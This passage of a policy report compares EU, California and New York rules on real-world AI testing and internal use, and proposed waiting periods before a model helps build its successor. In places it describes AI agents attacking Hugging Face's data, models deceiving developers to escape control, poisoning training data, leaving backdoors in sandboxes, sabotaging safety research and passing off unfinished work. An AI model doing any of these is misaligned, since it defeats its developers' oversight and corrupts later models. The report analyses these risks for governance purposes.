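The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added Article 60a to the AI Act. The article covers real-world tests of AI systems in products such as cars, trains, ships and aircraft. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, and the new testing rules apply from 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. Member states can choose whether to allow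 these tests. Those that do must write a national framework, notify the Commission and require an agreed plan for each test.

These frameworks must include most of Article 60's conditions, among them the time limit, consent and oversight. They don't have to include reversibility, which is point (k) of the list, because Article 60a imports only points (d) to (j). Reversibility was probably left out because some decisions, such as a car braking late, can't be reversed. That still leaves no reversibility requirement for the products most likely to kill someone during a test. Article 60 had never applied to these products, so the Omnibus didn't remove an existing protection. The frameworks must still ensure a high level of protection for health and safety.

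Consent protects fewer people here too. The Act defines the "subject" of a test as a person who participates in it. A passenger in a self-driving car clearly participates, but a pedestrian crossing in front of it probably doesn't, and nobody will have asked for the pedestrian's consent.

### What the code of practice adds during development

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that could cause harm on a large scale. Developers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter was written by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and colleagues. The code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

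Companies that sign the code promise to assess risk throughout a model's life, including during development. They run quick evaluations at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training computation or before giving the model new tools. They must complete a full assessment before release.

In Measure 4.2, the most important promise for exploratory steps, a company commits to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for things like tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability. If the risks are too high, it must reduce them before going on. The company therefore can't justify an unacceptable configuration by pointing to a safer one that should follow. In the earlier example of five configurations with risk levels of 2, 3, 4, 2 and 0, a company could reach the safest one under a limit of 4 but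 never under a limit of 3.

A ceiling of this kind suits catastrophic harm, because later safety cannot compensate for it. The ceiling does little to limit smaller risks that add up over many steps. Each company also defines its own acceptable risk levels, so a company that wants to accept temporarily higher risk can set its ceiling high enough to allow it, provided it can justify that choice to the AI Office.

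The code also encourages one type of exploratory step. After release, companies must give enough independent evaluators access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as one already judged safe. This helps outsiders find dangers the company missed, but more organisations then run models in the form that caused trouble in 2026.

Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model before they release it. The report covers how the company has used the model to develop other models, and its plans for the next six months. But a model that never reaches the market may not need a report. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, would be an example unless its internal use counted as placing it on the market.

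### California, New York and the federal government

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, refers directly to internal use. It applies most fully to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with over $10^{26}$ operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. As Pistillo notes, the framework must cover how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also review its safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively internally.

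The company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets itself. On the three-month schedule, if a new danger is equally likely to appear on any day, the office will read about it more than six weeks later on average. By comparison, OpenAI's agents took three days to get from the open internet to Hugging Face's data.

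Companies must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. It isn't clear that the attack on Hugging Face would qualify. Most categories of incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

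SB 53 doesn't give California the power to forbid or delay internal use. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. By comparison, Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to contribute $100 million after the attack.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, including on internal use. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help if one state received a warning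 about a model that companies in other states also used.

There appears to be no general federal rule on internal models. President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum told the Commerce Department to test for several abilities, including automating the development of other capable models, but it did not place this duty on developers. The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did apply to internal use, because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. But it was an export control, so it restricted who could use the models, not what the models could do.

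*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The plan would make companies tell the government how they use AI to develop new models. Other proposals would add a waiting period before a new model may do this work.

### A yardstick for responsible experiments

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, argues that introducing a new technology is always partly an experiment on society, because some of its effects appear only in use. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he gives 16 conditions for running such experiments responsibly, based on four principles from medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's choices and be fair. The table compares these conditions with the European rules for real-world tests and California's rules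 on internal use.

| Condition, in short | Article 60 | SB 53 on internal use |
|---|---|---|
| There is no other reasonable way to learn | No | No |
| Someone monitors risks and respects privacy | Yes | Partly |
| The experimenter can and will adapt or stop | Yes | Partly |
| The experimenter contains risks as far as is reasonable | Partly | Partly |
| The experiment grows deliberately, in steps | No | No |
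| The set-up is flexible and avoids lock-in | Partly | No |
| The experiment doesn't weaken society's resilience | No | No |
| Social benefits are a reasonable expectation | No | No |
| Responsibilities are clear | Yes | Partly |
| The people affected know about it | Yes, if they participate | No |
| A democratically legitimate body approves | Partly | No |
| The people affected can influence it | No | No |
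| They can withdraw | Yes | No |
| Vulnerable people get extra protection | Yes | No |
| Risks and benefits fall fairly | No | No |
| Harm is reversible, or victims get compensation | Yes | No |

Some of these judgements are debatable. Article 60 gets "partly" for approval because the authority's silence can count as consent. It also gets "partly" for containment because the plan must state where and on whom the test takes place but needn't show that harm will stay within those limits. SB 53 does worse in part because it is a transparency law. For example, Californian victims can still sue, but under other laws.

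Article 60's most serious omission is the first condition. The economic models gave a strong reason to accept exploratory risk only when acting was the only way to get the knowledge. A developer applying under Article 60 doesn't have to show that a simulation or a study of old records couldn't answer the same question. The hospital company, for instance, could learn a lot by ranking last year's applications, without affecting anyone's job. An authority could ask about this when it reviews the plan, but Article 60 doesn't require it to.

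Neither law requires a test to grow in steps. The code of practice lists staged access as an example of a safety measure, so developers of general-purpose models may choose it. But a company with approval for a test with 3,000 applicants could enrol them all on the first day.

### Too loose or too strict?

Critics who find the rules too loose focus on internal use. Writing for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors". The early record of Mythos Preview supports this, because its most worrying behaviour occurred before a rule that starts at release would have applied.

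European lawmakers have partly accepted the opposite complaint, that the rules deter useful work. In the Omnibus, the European Union acknowledges "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected", which it attributes to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. It postponed the high-risk requirements and, "to foster innovation", opened real-world testing to more products. The recitals explaining these changes give no figures for tests that companies abandoned, so it is hard to know how much testing the original rules prevented.

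Duties triggered by what a company learns could also deter testing. SB 53 requires summaries of "any" assessment of risk from internal use, so a company that does more assessments has more to report. The law limits this problem by also requiring a framework for such assessments, which means a company can't lawfully skip them all. California would reduce the problem further if it gave companies that promptly reported a danger the kind of protection from fines that the European sandboxes offer.

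Both groups of critics could be right, because they are mostly talking about different tests. A company that ranks 3,000 consenting job applicants in Europe needs an approved plan, a time limit and a way to reverse each decision. A company in California can give a new model access to the company's code and training runs without anyone's approval, and the state may first read about the risks three months later. Lawmakers could shorten the review for the hospital program and require one for the new model.

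## Waiting periods before a new model helps to build the next

A company that gives a new model access to its code and training runs usually wants help building the next one. The model may write the program that filters training data, grade answers to determine which earn rewards, or produce examples for its successor to learn from. If the successor does the same for the model after it, and people contribute less each time, the process becomes recursive self-improvement. In late 2026, several people proposed that companies should have to wait between finishing a model and using it this way.

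### Why this step is hard to undo

A model keeps what it learned from its predecessor even after the company withdraws the predecessor. Suppose a model grades answers for its successor's training and tends to accept work that looks finished but isn't. By the time somebody notices, the successor has learned to produce such work and is grading answers for a third model. The company then has to retrain both later models, and if nobody recorded which model gave which grade, it may have to go back to the last model it trained before the first model began grading.

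The damage could also be deliberate. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, worries that agents could poison the training data for future models and leave backdoors in the sandboxes meant to hold them. Deleting the agents wouldn't close the backdoors. As with agents that can edit their own safety checks, the company would be trusting one model with the tools needed to check the next.

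A fault can spread to more models the longer it goes unnoticed and the shorter the time between models. If a new model starts work on its successor every two months and a fault takes six months to notice, the fault can reach three successors. If the interval is one month, it can reach six. Faster development therefore makes the same fault harder to reverse, even if the company finds it just as quickly.

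METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned early that internal use alone could pose unacceptable risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats from internal use separately. In both cases, Anthropic thinks it would probably prevent a catastrophe if it knew about a model's misalignment or if the misalignment appeared only in some contexts. It calls prevention only "somewhat likely" when misalignment is both unknown and pervasive, which is also the type most likely to pass to a successor unnoticed.

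### What the companies' policies say

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and its current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic can reach the policy's threshold for automated AI research in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the baseline rate. In the second case, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

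On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold by the second route. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that it didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned only that model, while the announcement concerned where the company's research is heading.

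Counting expectations makes sense because a benchmark can show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts for future models, because Anthropic removed them from the assessment that METR published.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had reported a less than twofold acceleration, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so it helps that the policy treats the threshold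 as an early warning.

Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. These records could make the step easier to reverse, since they might show which model wrote a program or graded an answer. None of the plans Zinner lists would stop Anthropic from using its models for research. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't commit to following alone. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company is preparing a separate policy on how fast development should go.

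The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a higher bar for its "Critical" level of AI self-improvement. A model would reach it by being a superhuman research agent, or by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews the safety case for any model that reaches certain AI research thresholds before using it internally at large scale. Anthropic's threshold gives an earlier warning than OpenAI's but leads to less drastic action.

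### The proposed waits

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on self-improvement. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

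Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. The recommended period is 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure to balance safety against investors' demands for new models. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic can still use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days. That is useful if the model finds holes in the company's defences. But the exemption gives an untested model access to safety research first, and Anthropic itself has identified sabotage of that research as one of the dangers. Anthropic could reduce this risk by letting the new model look for problems while an older one, or a person, writes the repairs.

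Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a broader restriction with a more precise starting point. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model made during training. Under Wang's rule, the developer sends an auditor a hash of each checkpoint it may want to use. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights. Even a small change to the weights would produce a different hash, and the auditor never needs to see the weights. For a set number of days after sending the hash, the developer can use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because faults in long tasks, memory or large groups of agents take longer to find.

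With a 30-day wait, a company that files a checkpoint on 1 March can start using it on 31 March. If further training produces a better checkpoint and the company files it on 20 March, it can use that one from 19 April. Training continues during the wait. Wang decided against blocking it because developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testing, and because better training methods would accumulate during the delay and could cause a sudden jump afterwards.

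The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. To exempt harmless models, it would apply only above a minimum capability level, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would be penalized. In an emergency, the auditor could permit the early release of one named checkpoint to deal with a specific incident, for example if a harmful model was causing damage and a repaired one could counter it. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or revoke that permission.

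| Proposal | When the wait starts | Length | What the company can't do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | After training | 60 to 90 days at first | Use the model to make future frontier models more capable |
| Anthropic's own rule | After training | 14 days | The same |
| Wang | When the auditor receives the fingerprint | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Use the checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing |
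| Patel | At public release | At least 90 days | Use the model to build its successor |

A fingerprint proves that a checkpoint existed by a certain date, but it can't show what the company did with it afterwards. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that any delay on internal use therefore needs audited records of how a company uses its computing power. Otherwise the company could run the forbidden work on unmonitored machines. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think thorough auditing could keep the error in such records to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. That may be accurate enough to enforce a limit on total computing, but a company might need only a small hidden share to break a waiting rule.

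### How much delay a wait would cause

During a wait, a company continues its research with the previous model, which may be only slightly worse. A 60-day wait therefore doesn't simply add 60 days for each new model. A simple model shows what it depends on. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to the capability $A$ of the best model that researchers may use, and that this model is always $w$ days old:

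$$\frac{dA}{dt}=k\,A(t-w).$$

Capability then grows exponentially at a rate $g$ that satisfies $g=k\,e^{-gw}$. The table shows how long capability takes to double.

| Doubling time without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 190 days | 218 days |
| 30 days | 39 days | 60 days |
| 7 days | 14 days | 29 days |

The wait has little effect while progress is slow and a large effect once progress is fast. This fits Amodei's description of it as a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction under control. But the equation leaves out human researchers and computing power, so it probably exaggerates the effect.

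The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has a more detailed model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used it to estimate how long different waiting periods would delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

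| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
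| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |

These results come from a model, not measurements, because no company has yet built several generations of AI under such a rule. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. They come from the same model as Gould and Bostock's, so the similar results don't confirm each other. Lifland generously assumes that the 60- to 90-day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Anthropic's wait covers only models that advance the frontier, so a company following that rule might avoid part of the delay by improving its models in small steps.

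Even at face value, the estimated delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, which he wrote could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock's 126 days is about a third of a year. To achieve a longer delay, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested in August, in *How to pace the US frontier*, that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This would also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or pass its own goals to the next model.

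Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates with his model that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. The company can continue its other research in the meantime, including much of the work that improves models.

Limiting computing power might slow progress more. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that allowing companies to spend only 15% of their computing on making models more capable would delay a runaway acceleration by a year. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a reason to prefer such a limit. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli puts the share below half because the company was also running more experiments on more machines. In the formula he uses, progress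 is proportional to $L^{0.55}C^{0.45}$, where $L$ is research labour and $C$ is computing power. Doubling labour alone raises the pace of progress by 46%, while doubling computing power as well raises it by 100%. A waiting period restricts only the labour that new models provide, not computing power.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) recommends combining a computing limit for an immediate slowdown with a lag on internal use for its longer-term benefits, if both are politically possible.

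### Should the public get the model first?

Patel supports Amodei's wait but wants it to begin only when the public gets the model. He argues mainly that a company that doesn't trust its alignment and monitoring enough for public release should trust the model even less to build a successor, because the successor will be able to do everything that made the current model frightening, and more. He also argues that the problems a company must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before self-improvement.

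The second claim is too strong. A model might never exceed its instructions but still explain how to make a dangerous virus if someone words the request cleverly enough. Releasing it to a hundred million people could be reckless, while letting a few hundred vetted engineers use it to write training code might be fairly safe. Another model might have excellent filters against dangerous requests but sometimes write weak safety tests for its successor. It would do little harm to users, but its work inside the company could do lasting damage.

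Patel's argument is much stronger for misalignment than for misuse. Anthropic's August assessment supports the argument about misalignment, because the company considers catastrophic harm from misalignment less likely in external use than in internal use. A company that withholds a model because the model deceives its users or evades monitors has a strong reason not to let it train another. The reason is weaker if the company is only worried that outsiders might misuse the model, though stolen passwords or a malicious employee could still lead to misuse inside the company.

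Public use wouldn't necessarily reveal the faults that matter most when a model helps to build the next one. Patel would let companies release models that refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use them to catch up. Under his rule, Anthropic could use Mythos for internal research once Fable had been public for 90 days. But Fable's users would have tested it on almost everything except advanced AI research, the work Mythos was about to do. Mythos Preview showed its most worrying early behaviour in internal work.

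The stronger argument for Patel's rule is that a public release would let governments and independent researchers see what a company's best model can do before it helps to build a better one. Patel expects companies to keep their best models private for longer, because a public release requires classifiers, interfaces and legal work that self-improvement doesn't need. Companies may also delay a release to avoid a public backlash against models that replace workers. As progress speeds up, a delay of the same length would mean a larger difference in capability between private and public models.

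That difference already matters in practice, because Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's 14-day rule still lets it use an unreleased model for capability research after two weeks, while Patel's rule would forbid that use entirely. *Beware delaying public deployment* had warned in July against holding back public releases without also delaying development and internal use.

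Patel's rule would also encourage companies to release models too early, though he says they should take the time they need for safeguards. Each extra month spent improving safeguards before release would delay the model's use in research by a month. A law could reduce this pressure by starting the waiting period when independent evaluators and a large group of vetted outside users receive the model. Outsiders would learn less than from a full release, but unvetted people couldn't use the model to make weapons.

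### Slowing down or stopping

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks that only stopping is enough. He compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in fog too thick to see the edge, where slowing down only postpones the fall. He calculates that if Anthropic will lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations, a 14-day wait for each gives people 84 more days. This is more than twice the 37 days that Gould and Bostock estimate, because he assumes that no progress happens during the waits.

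Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling even a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

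A numerical example shows where the two disagree. If each of six generations carries a 5% chance that people permanently lose control, the total risk is 26%. If testing during each wait halves the risk per generation, the total falls to 14%, and the waits are well worth having. If testing finds nothing that the company can fix, the total stays at 26% and any disaster comes later. If the company stops, it no longer adds to the risk itself, but if a less careful competitor with a 10% risk per generation takes its place, the total rises to 47%.

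Amodei's position therefore depends on the waits producing real safety improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises him for asserting, with little argument, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Häggström's position is strongest if other companies would stop too. But he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do, and he objects that Anthropic won't adopt even the longer waits on its own.

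Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that halting progress and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder, and prefers to adjust the speed. By contrast, Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which suggests it has room to slow down. Lifland and his colleagues would go further than Amodei by pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating an international slowdown. If China refused, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

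### Waiting for a date or for evidence

A fixed wait is easy to understand and doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model is safe. A company also gains little by rushing its tests. But the option value of waiting comes from learning, and a company could let 90 days pass without learning anything. A fixed wait is also just as long for a well-understood model as for a poorly understood one.

The alternative is to wait until the evidence is good enough. Another of Amodei's principles would block the training or use of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. Lifland, Halstead and their co-authors describe a version in which independent assessors enforce a maximum risk, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. They consider this the best system in theory but worry that assessments would be subjective and that a malicious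 or incompetent government could abuse them. The limit would need to be strict, since a 1% monthly risk amounts to about 11% over a year.

To compare the two approaches, suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault, and each day of testing has the same chance of finding the fault if it exists. The company wants the chance of an undiscovered fault to fall below 1% before it uses the model for research.

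| Average time testing needs to find the fault | Clean days needed | Chance of a fault after 14 clean days | Chance of a fault after 90 clean days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 12 | 0.7% | Almost zero |
| 30 days | 72 | 6.5% | 0.6% |
| 120 days | 288 | 9.0% | 5.0% |

No single waiting period suits all three cases. Fourteen days is enough for the first, but even 90 days is far too short for the third. Detection can be that slow in practice. The earliest of Anthropic's test incidents went unnoticed for about three months.

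An evidence rule adapts to these differences, but only if the company knows how good its tests are. If a company believes its tests take five days on average to find a fault, when they actually take 120, it will start using the model after 12 days with a 9% chance that the model still has a fault. A minimum wait of 90 days would reduce that chance to 5%. Companies have a commercial reason to trust their own tests, so it seems best to require a minimum wait as well as good evidence. Without the evidence requirement, a company could start using a model just because the wait was over.

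Anthropic's delay to pretraining already has this form. It lasts at least six weeks, and the company will extend it in January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Anthropic currently makes that judgement itself, but METR's staff, who already have roughly the same access as employees, could decide instead if Anthropic or a regulator gave them the authority.
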